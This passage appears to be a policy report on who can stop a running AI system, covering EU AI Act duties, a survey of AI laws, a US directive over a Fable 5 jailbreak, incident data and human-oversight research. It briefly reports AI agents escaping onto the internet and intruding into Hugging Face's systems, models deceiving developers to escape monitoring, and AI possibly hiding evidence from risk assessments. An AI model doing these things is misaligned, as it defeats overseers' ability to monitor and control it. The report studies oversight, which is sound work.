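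Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Union extended this exemption to later copies of the same model, so a private utility could buy a control system with no stop function in 2029 if the developer sold the first copy in November 2027. It is unclear how the exemption applies to a system that keeps learning, because its behavior can change a great deal while its design stays the same.

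### From the stop button to the recall

Once the rules apply, five parties will have a role in stopping a high-risk system or the model beneath it.

| Who | Power or duty | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Person overseeing the system (Article 14(4)(e)) | Can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure | That person's own judgment |
| Operator (Article 26(5)) | Must suspend use, and tell the developer or distributor and the authority | Reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed |
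| Developer (Article 20) | Must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system | Reason to think that the system breaks the Act's rules |
| National market surveillance authority (Articles 79 to 83) | Can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, and can act itself if the company does not | An evaluation that finds a risk, or missing paperwork |
| European Commission (Article 93) | Can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it | The Commission's view that this is necessary |

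The developer must build the stop function and explain it in the instructions. The operator then decides who may use it, and must choose people with enough training and authority. As Perez points out, no public body has power over the stop function. The closest equivalent is a recall, which includes disabling a system that customers already have, according to the consolidated text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

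Suppose the battery agent counts as high-risk, the rules are in force, and it is 18:03 with 36 megawatts missing. The operator's employee could press the button but is reluctant to because the evening has been profitable. The operator must suspend the agent if it has reason to think people are in danger, as they might be if the grid is close to a blackout. If the agent has only pushed up the price, the operator has no such duty, because the Act's definition of risk covers health, safety and fundamental rights but not market manipulation.

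The developer has to act only if it has reason to think the agent breaks the AI Act's rules. The national authority must first evaluate the agent, and may then give the company up to 15 working days to fix or recall it. The Commission could have the underlying model recalled and, if the model's developer refused, could fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grid operator, which noticed the problem first, has no special role under the Act, and its power to order 60 megawatts comes from electricity law.

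The Act requires a system to "come to a halt in a safe state" but does not define a safe state, so it is unclear whether the battery's stop button may cut the output to zero. The Act also requires the parties to inform one another. Perez observes that these duties set the order in which companies hear about a problem but not the order in which they act, and that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

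The duty to act can also move away from the company best able to carry it out. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, legally becomes its developer. The original developer then loses that role for that system, even if it still runs the model on its own servers.

The 2026 amendments partly address this problem. The original developer must now tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes, and give it technical access for testing. This should help with the divided knowledge that Reed and colleagues described. But the duty is meant to help the new developer show that it complies with the Act, and does not extend to helping that developer stop the system in an emergency. The original developer is also exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

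Public supervision is also divided. The AI Office, part of the Commission, is the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities instead supervise the infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III and certain systems that financial institutions provide. If a large AI company built the battery agent on its own model, the Commission could recall the model, but only a national authority could recall the agent.

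### Seven laws out of forty

Perez surveyed forty AI-governance instruments to count how many provide for stopping a running system. The survey includes laws and international agreements whose main purpose is to govern AI, along with technical standards and company policies. It excludes laws about existing activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only prohibit a certain kind of output. Perez does not claim to have covered every country.

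Seven of the forty laws contain a binding stop requirement. Perez counts a law if it lets an authority order a halt, requires a company to carry one out, or requires developers to build in the ability to halt. One of the seven is the AI Act, and the other six are listed below.

| Law | Who may or must act | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AI Transparency Act (2024) | Developer | A licensee has changed the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated | That licensee's use |
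| China's Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Developer, then regulators | Illegal content, then refusal to correct it or serious circumstances | The content, then the service |
| China's measures on human-like AI services (2026) | Service provider, then regulators | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a violation | The service |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (2020) | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The system |
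| South Korea's Framework Act on AI (2026) | Minister of Science and ICT | A violation of the Act, found by an investigation | The company's provision of the system |
| Vietnam's Law on AI (2025) | Developer and state agencies | A serious incident | The system |

The fraction is less striking given what the forty include. Thirteen are American state statutes on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately. Another eleven are voluntary, such as the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so they could not contain a binding requirement. Seven of the remaining sixteen have a binding requirement.

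Only three of the forty, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. The others provide for suspending a service, blocking content or ending a customer's license. The EU has postponed its provisions for stopping a system, so only the Korean and Vietnamese ones are in force.

None of the forty provides for stopping an agent at several of its six sites at once. Perez also found no law in force that lists servers, processors or the power supply as places where someone may be required to stop an agent.

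### Who decides that it is time to stop?

Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, the operator decides whether it has reason to suspect a risk. Perez calls this a "self-judging trigger", because the company that has to stop also decides whether the threshold for stopping has been met. The operator monitors the system by following the developer's instructions, and the Act gives the operator no independent way to find risks that the developer missed.

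Developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for general-purpose models, similarly promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its systemic risks are unacceptable, and each developer decides what is acceptable. Anthropic's safety policy also acknowledges that, at a certain level of capability, AI systems might do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and might also be good at hiding evidence. The company's judgment about a model could then depend on work by that model or one like it.

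One reason to let companies judge for themselves is that the battery's operator has the agent's forecasts and logs, while an outside authority sees only a meter reading. Another is that a court could review the operator's judgment later. The duty arises when the operator has "reason to consider" that there is a risk, and the court could decide that it had such a reason even if it saw no risk at the time. An operator that ignored ten alarms would have a weak defense. But a court can only rule afterward, and the agent may do its damage within minutes.

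Exchanges' price bands respond to sudden price moves, which everyone can see. AI law has few triggers of this kind. Some authorities can order a stop after finding that a company broke a rule, but someone has to detect the breach first. Perez found only two triggers that depend on danger and that the regulated company does not judge, one in South Korea and one in Vietnam.

### South Korea and Vietnam

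South Korea's provision dates from 2020, before the current generation of AI. If people are in imminent danger of death or injury, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, service provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse.

The trigger is clear and independent of the company, but the rest of the arrangement is weak. The law lets the science minister recommend that companies adopt a shutdown function, but it doesn't require them to build one. An agency could therefore order a shutdown that the system can't perform, and the company might argue that this is good cause to refuse. Since every central agency has the same power, no particular agency has to prepare to use it. Perez doubts that the scheme could cope with an emergency.

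South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, did not fix this. It requires developers and operators to manage risks and respond to accidents, and lets the science minister order a company to stop a violation after an investigation. It mentions the emergency shutdown only in a provision to fund research into how such a shutdown might work.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, allocates responsibilities more fully than any other national law in the survey. After a serious incident, the developer must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Operators and users must record and report the incident and help resolve it. State agencies can require a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting to see whether the developer acts.

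The main weakness of these powers is that they apply only after an incident. A Vietnamese grid operator that expected an agent to cause a blackout at 18:10 could not rely on them at 18:03 unless something serious had already gone wrong. The law lets the state suspend a system for risk alone, but only during a grace period for systems that were already running when the law took effect. That period ends in March 2027 for most of these systems and in September 2027 for those in healthcare, education and finance. After that, the authorities will have to use the power that depends on an incident.

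The two laws would also treat a financial crash differently. South Korea's trigger covers physical harm to people, so it would not apply to a trading agent that wiped out savings. Vietnam's could apply if the authorities regarded the crash as a serious incident.

### American orders and state laws

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 on advanced AI in June 2026. According to Perez, the order directs officials to design a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to developers' most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The same section states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

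The order assigns security tasks to five officials, including the secretaries of homeland security, war and the treasury, but puts none of them in charge. It also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. According to Perez, the order does not establish who may order a company to halt a running model.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 directly addresses AI that controls critical infrastructure. It requires the operator of such a system to write a risk management policy that considers a recognized framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. The Act gives no state official a specific power to stop the system. Legislators in other states, including Ohio, have introduced similar bills.

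Montana's law is mainly a limit on government. The state may restrict the private use of computers for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. A company that received a shutdown order could try to invoke that rule. Preventing a blackout would presumably count as a compelling interest, but the state might still have to show that a milder measure, such as capping the battery's output, would not have been enough.

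Other states have mostly required disclosure. California and New York require developers to report certain incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but neither state authorizes the office that receives the report to stop the model. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would create that authority at the federal level.

### The June 2026 directive

The federal government found another way to have an AI model stopped. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. This was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use, but with safeguards that passed requests about subjects such as cybersecurity to a weaker model.

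Three days later, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

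The letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. The fullest public account of the government's reasons is in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), by Anthropic, which objected to them. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

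Anthropic complied but disagreed. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company argued that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would halt almost all releases of advanced models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

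The company had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, and the government may have had evidence that it did not share. Because the directive is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether such evidence existed or what evidence would justify another directive, which makes it hard for any developer to prepare.

The episode shows how much the scope of a stop can depend on technical details. The government had ordered a restriction on foreign users, but Anthropic had no way to separate them from the rest, so it withdrew access for everyone. American customers had no access until the company restored it in stages over the following weeks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to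 check their users' nationality.

Export controls are also poorly suited to stopping a dangerous agent. They restrict who may have access to a technology, which makes sense if the concern is that foreign hackers will misuse a model. But if an American company's agent were destabilizing an American power grid, banning foreign users would not address the problem.

### Powers in other laws

Perez's survey excludes laws about existing activities, so it leaves out many of the powers that matter most for markets and infrastructure. Texas, for example, must suspend, revoke or restrict the authorization of an automated vehicle that is not in safe operational condition. This is a binding power over an AI system, but it doesn't count toward the seven because it comes from the transportation code.

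The rules for exchanges and power grids also apply to AI systems. The kill switch that RTS 6 requires has to work on an algorithm that learns, and a grid operator's binding instructions apply to a battery that an agent runs. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares national policies, notes that American agencies use powers from existing law and that Britain relies on its existing sector regulators. A country without an AI statute can therefore still have several officials who may stop a trading agent.

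The survey is better evidence about AI statutes than about how many AI systems someone has the power to stop. Sector rules do not necessarily fill every gap. An exchange can cancel an agent's orders, but the agent may go on trading elsewhere. A grid operator can order 60 megawatts from one battery, but it has no authority over the company whose model runs that battery and hundreds of others. In the EU, the Commission can require that company to withdraw a general-purpose model, though probably not quickly enough to help a grid operator that is already short of power.

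## Do the people and institutions in charge intervene in time?

A power to stop an AI system is useful only if someone uses it before the system does much harm. Perez searched the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalog of reported harms and near harms involving AI, for evidence of how often people intervene in time.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified 1,400 incidents for the study without seeing the other's answers. Where they disagreed, Perez either decided the case personally or applied rules written in advance. The study kept the 1,213 incidents in which AI had played more than an incidental part.

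In 972 of them, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky, and the driver died. The table shows what stopped the system in the other 241.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
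| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff built into the system | 32 |

The built-in cutoff, the closest thing to what people usually mean by a kill switch, stopped the system in fewer than 3 percent of the incidents.

Many of the other stops came too late for the first victims. Perez counts the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 as a stop, but two of the planes had already crashed, killing 346 people. A withdrawal after a completed harm is not supposed to count, but this rule is hard to apply consistently. The study counts Uber's suspension of self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, but not a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots a few days after one ran into a small child.

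### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez concluded that in 340 of the other 972 cases, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible only in principle. In 506 of these, the means of stopping the system existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make the company use it. In the other 126, someone would first have had to develop the technology.

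American courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Researchers and defendants challenged its accuracy and racial skew for years. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution had the authority to review and suspend it. The Tesla lacked the necessary technology, and no rule could have made its cameras recognize the trailer.

The balance between the two depends heavily on the kind of harm and the kind of system.

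| Incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic systems, any harm | 5 | 30 |

The time available to intervene probably explains much of the reversal. A platform can still limit the damage by deleting a fake image an hour after it appears, so the outcome depends mainly on whether anyone is required to delete it. A car may have only a second or two to detect an obstacle. Chatbots account for another 18 of the 51 physical cases, mostly involving self-harm or medical advice. In those cases, a built-in stop would have to detect that a conversation had become dangerous.

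Agentic systems were also stopped more often than simpler ones, in 32 percent of incidents compared with 18 percent. Perez can't tell whether this is because people watch agentic systems more warily or because those systems are more dangerous. The result also depends on judgments of how autonomous each system was, and those judgments were among the study's least reliable.

### Limits of the incident record

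The database contains only reported incidents. A trading firm that halts a faulty algorithm before losing any money has no reason to tell the public, so the database probably misses many successful interventions. The 80 percent figure describes known AI incidents and is weak evidence of how often people catch faults in general.

Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. They could also both be wrong, as Perez found when checking 24 mostly difficult cases on which they had agreed and changing the answer in five. The main finding still looks robust, because nothing stopped the system in 83 percent of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically.

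The finding that the missing element was usually authority is weaker because it depends on a rule about platform content. Under this rule, when AI-generated material such as a deepfake spread on a platform, the gap counted as legal because the platform had no duty to remove the material. The gap could equally count as technical because platforms lack the technology to screen such material reliably. In 78 cases, the rule decided between conflicting classifications by the two models. Reclassifying those cases as technical would lower the legal share from 80 to 68 percent. Both models cited the rule in explaining 249 of the 506 legal cases, and reclassifying all of those would lower the share to about 41 percent. The reversal for physical harm does not depend on this rule.

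The record contains very little about markets or infrastructure, and Perez breaks the results down by harm and autonomy rather than by industry. Of the 632 incidents in which a stop was possible but missing, 35 involved agentic systems. At least 23 of those were vehicles or robots, so at most 12 could have involved an agent that traded or ran a power plant.

The data also end in May 2026, two months before agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI, which had far better access to the agents, took another four days to trace the intrusion to them. Like Hugging Face, an exchange or grid operator may have to block an agent it knows nothing about.

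### Watching a machine that rarely fails

A better law or switch might have made no difference in the 340 incidents where someone could have acted but did not. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026), about 12 people walked past a man whose clothing had caught in an escalator at a station near Boston on 27 February; none of them pressed the stop button, and he died ten days later. In a similar accident at the same station in July, the person ahead pressed the button, and WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider injured a hand.

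Control room staff are trained and paid to watch for trouble, but automation makes this harder, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who mostly has to watch and take over when the automation fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and the person now gets little practice at it. Even a motivated person can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Because operators of the most reliable systems almost never have to intervene, those systems may need the most investment in training.

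Researchers still find these problems with AI. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists loss of skill, over-reliance and reduced situation awareness among the possible side effects of automation. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An employee who has traded a battery's power by hand all evening knows how much charge is left and which way the price is moving, but one who is alerted by an alarm at 18:03 has to work this out before acting.

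People also learn to ignore alarms, often for good reasons. Suppose the battery agent makes a decision every five minutes, or 28,800 in 100 days, and one of those is a serious mistake. Its monitor catches every mistake but also gives a false alarm on 1 percent of normal decisions. Over the 100 days, the employee gets about 288 false alarms and one real one. Someone who dismissed every alarm would be right more than 99 percent of the time. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that an AI tool that adds its own alerts can make this worse.

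### When the advice is wrong

Many overseers rely on the machine they are supposed to check to alert them to problems. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and disregard evidence against it. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow the machine's advice despite having the information to reject it.

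In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch a set of gauges in a simplified flight simulator. Some students had help from a computer that was very reliable but not perfect. When the computer failed to point out an event, the students who relied on it responded 59 percent of the time, while students with no computer responded to the same events 97 percent of the time.

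Professionals make similar errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
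|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment had no unaided readings for comparison, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions improving accuracy rather than wrong ones reducing it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes another experiment, with 223 health professionals, that did have a baseline. It reports that correct advice greatly improved the professionals' decisions, and that wrong advice made their decisions significantly less accurate than they were without any advice.

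Showing people an AI's reasoning often fails to help them catch its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases, saw a language model's answer and tried again. When the model's answer was biased, the odds that their second attempt was no better than their first were about 46 times as high. Seeing the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to more than 5,800, and an unchanged diagnosis may only mean that a bad answer was no help.

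People also make the opposite mistake of disregarding good advice. In a randomized trial of 50 physicians, those who could use a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those who couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. A supervisor who did the same might shut down a trading agent that was right.

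In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. This is a problem for oversight of capable systems, but an overseer is there mainly to catch rare, serious failures, and may still be worth having despite slightly lowering average performance if those failures are bad enough.

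These are mostly medical experiments, in which one person judges one case at a time, whereas a control-room operator deals with a plant that keeps changing. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) came closer to those conditions by testing 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Of the four groups of 23, one had no support, one had filtered alarms, one had filtered alarms and on-screen procedures, and one had both plus AI advice. In the hardest task, a fault in the cooling system set off many alarms, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until a colleague in the field could repair the fault.

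Amazu and colleagues examined data that a plant's computers could record anyway, such as how quickly participants reacted and how many procedures they opened, and found that some of it helps to predict whether an operator will respond correctly. A plant could use such measures to detect that an operator is struggling and call for help. But the participants were students with an average age of 25, who may behave quite differently from a crew with 20 years' experience, and people might object to software that constantly assesses them.

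### Seconds and minutes

Taking over from a machine is much slower than reacting to a simple signal. A person waiting for a light to come on can press a button about a quarter of a second after it does. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control of an automated car. There was no emergency, and the drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds.

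| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Inverters shut down after misreading the frequency during the Blue Cut fire | 0.01 seconds |
| A person responds to an expected light | About 0.25 seconds |
| Drivers take back control of an automated car | 2 to 26 seconds |
| The Iberian grid collapses after the first major disconnection | 27 seconds |
| Knight Capital's faulty software trades | 45 minutes |

No overseer could have stopped the inverters. On the Iberian grid, a person would have had to understand the problem and choose the right response in about the time the slowest driver needed to take the wheel. Knight's staff had plenty of time to press a button, but the software kept running, at a loss of about $10 million a minute, because they did not understand what was wrong, and their first repair made it worse. German nuclear safety standards allow for such delays by requiring automatic systems to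 control an accident for the first 30 minutes without help from the operators.

The time an intervention takes is the sum of several delays. Suppose the battery stops delivering its full 60 megawatts at 18:00. The alarm takes 30 seconds to go off, and the engineer on duty needs two minutes to understand it. Reaching a manager authorized to stop the agent takes another three minutes, and withdrawing the agent's bid and canceling its passwords takes 30 seconds. The agent stops at 18:06, but the grid needed the power only until 18:05.

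An alarm twice as fast would save only 15 seconds. Letting the engineer act without permission would save three minutes, enough to stop the agent at 18:03. A company can make this change without new technology, but it has to accept that the engineer will sometimes stop an agent that was working properly.

### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Many laws depend on people being able to catch a machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight when governments use algorithms, for example to decide on bail or welfare benefits. Green thought the evidence suggested that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for.

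Green's second objection is that a duty of oversight can do harm even when everyone obeys it. An agency that wants to use a flawed algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the employee who makes the final decision. The employee's presence makes the algorithm look safe, which helps the agency adopt it. If the algorithm then makes a mistake, the agency and the software company can blame the employee for not catching it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the related point that a system can influence what people notice and how confident they feel while they remain formally responsible for the decision.

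Green proposes a process called institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. For the battery, a regulator might ask the operator to run drills in which the agent secretly misbehaves, and to report how many faults its staff caught and how long they took. If the staff caught only three of ten faults, the operator could not rely on them as its main safeguard.

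This objection is strong where a law permits a risky system because a person is watching it, but it is a weaker argument for removing the person. Automatic protection handles only the failures its designers foresaw, and during the Blue Cut fire, the grid operator's staff may have prevented larger losses by holding three solar plants back. Green was also writing about government decisions, where an agency can often keep its old procedure while it waits for evidence, but a grid with thousands of new batteries to coordinate may have no workable manual procedure to go back to.

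The EU's AI Act recognizes automation bias but does little about it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that developers must enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system. Such awareness may prevent only some errors. In a follow-up to the flight experiment, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Bonnie Rosenblatt (2000) found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Pairs of people also did no better than individuals, which is discouraging for companies that rely on a second person to catch mistakes.

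### Designs that help

Making people think before they see the machine's answer has better support. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) gave 199 people a nutrition task. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing an explanation did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that asks its staff which software to use might reject them. The designs also take time, so they suit approving the next day's trading limits better than responding to an alarm.

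Explanations can help if they make the AI's answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with help from an AI, and explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking much less work. Unlike a page of reasoning, a single line from the battery agent showing the 60 megawatts instructed, the 24 delivered and the price forecast would make checking much easier, because the engineer could compare it with the meter in seconds.

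Another approach is to warn people earlier. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a formaldehyde simulator with an AI panel that shows the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounds. This could give operators extra minutes to respond. It could also cause errors of omission if operators came to assume that nothing was wrong whenever the panel showed no warning.

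A designer can also block dangerous choices. *Don't blame me* (2026) uses the example of a person overseeing a drone in an emergency, who might be safer with fewer options. In its experiment, a simulated AI leaves the overseer six, four, two or one of six possible actions and grays out the rest as unsafe. The paper examines the dilemma this creates, because the person was there to be genuinely responsible. With one option left, the overseer does little more than press the button the AI has chosen. Limits like these are easier to defend when people set and test them in advance, as with an exchange's price bands, than when the supervised system chooses them.

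The most direct answer to lapses of attention is to make stopping the default, so that a distracted supervisor causes a delay rather than a disaster. Some trains have a dead man's handle, which applies the brakes unless the driver holds it down. The EU's limit on repeated orders by a trading algorithm works in a similar way. Stopping by default works well for a trading algorithm that can stop without hurting anyone else, but not for a battery supplying a grid already short of power.

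## When does stopping do harm, and who decides on a restart?

Disconnecting a battery from a grid that is short of power can black out a neighborhood, even if nothing was wrong with the agent running the battery. An escalator's emergency stop can throw riders off their feet. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

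Stopping a whole industry can do far more harm. In 2010, after the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order because officials had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, but the government issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and Perez cites an estimate of roughly 60,000 lost jobs. In *The Labor Market Effects of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Oil Drilling Moratorium* (2014), however, the economist Joseph Aldy found a net increase in employment in Louisiana's coastal parishes.

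### How sure should a supervisor be?

Suppose an alarm goes off and the supervisor thinks there is a probability *p* that the system is faulty. A needless stop costs *C*, and a missed fault costs *L*. If the supervisor stops the system, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the stop is needless only when there is no fault. If the supervisor lets it run, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. Stopping is therefore cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

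*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a needless stop costs $2 million and a missed fault costs $100 million, the threshold for stopping is a fault probability of 2/102, or about 2 percent. A supervisor who is 95 percent sure that nothing is wrong should still stop the system, because the expected cost is $5 million for letting it run and only $1.9 million for stopping it.

Now suppose the supervisor works for a firm that would bear the full cost of a needless stop but only $10 million of the loss from a missed fault, with the public bearing the rest. The firm's threshold is 2/12, or about 17 percent. At a 5 percent chance of a fault, the firm expects to lose $500,000 by continuing and $1.9 million by stopping, so it continues.

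| Who holds the switch | Share of *C* | Share of *L* | Stops when the chance of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everyone's losses | $2 million | $100 million | 2% |
| The firm | $2 million | $10 million | 17% |
| An official who answers for accidents but not for needless stops | Nothing | $100 million | 0% |

All three could have the same alarm, logs and estimate of the danger, and they would still act at different times. If the firm controls the switch, it will fail to use it in some cases where a stop would be worthwhile, while an official in control will stop the system too often.

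Reducing the harm from needless stops justifies a lower threshold for stopping. Fable 5's safeguards, for example, pass suspicious requests to a weaker model, so a user whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests, to block many requests that are probably harmless.

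Under the formula, a justified stop costs nothing and prevents the entire loss. If stopping costs $2 million whether or not there is a fault, and prevents only half of the $100 million loss, the threshold rises to 4 percent, because *p* × 50 has to exceed 2. The formula also covers only two choices, stopping or continuing, but the operator could instead cap the battery's output or wait a minute for another meter reading. Someone also has to estimate *p*. An aviation regulator can draw on thousands of flights, but a new agent has no such record, and the formula is little help to a supervisor who can't tell a 2 percent risk from a 17 percent one.

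Another assumption is that the threshold doesn't affect the chance of trouble. In a stock market it might, because traders know in advance what will trigger a halt.

### Selling before the halt

An investor who can sell at any time may be willing to hold shares through a bad day. If a halt is close, the same investor may sell at once to avoid having to keep the shares while bad news comes in. If enough investors did this, they would push the price down to the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) describes how traders who fear being stuck submit aggressive orders at worse prices than they would otherwise accept.

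*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market with a circuit breaker. In the model, volatility rose sharply and trading surged as prices approached the limit, which made the halt more likely. The researchers found support for these predictions in market data. According to MIT Sloan, they isolated the breaker's effect by running the model with and without one. That comparison is impossible in a real crash, because nobody can see how far prices would have fallen under different rules.

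A circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on why they trade, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). A halt does harm when it stops people from passing risks to others more willing to bear them, but it can help when many people are speculating irrationally. The paper's model therefore doesn't imply that regulators should abolish circuit breakers.

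Under the circuit breakers that China introduced on 4 January 2016, a 5 percent fall in an index of 300 large companies paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall ended it for the day. The index reached both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, this time within half an hour of the opening. Regulators suspended the breakers that night. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the breakers failed to stabilize the market and contributed to volatility.

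The narrow gap between the limits probably made matters worse. When trading resumed after the first pause, another fall of about 2 percentage points would close the market, so sellers had to hurry. In the United States, the gap between the first two thresholds is 6 points. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that the market-wide breaker also strengthened the pull of China's separate limits on individual stocks. By one measure, the pull of a stock's upper limit was six times as strong when the index was within 3 percent of the breaker, but few stocks reached their upper limit during the collapse.

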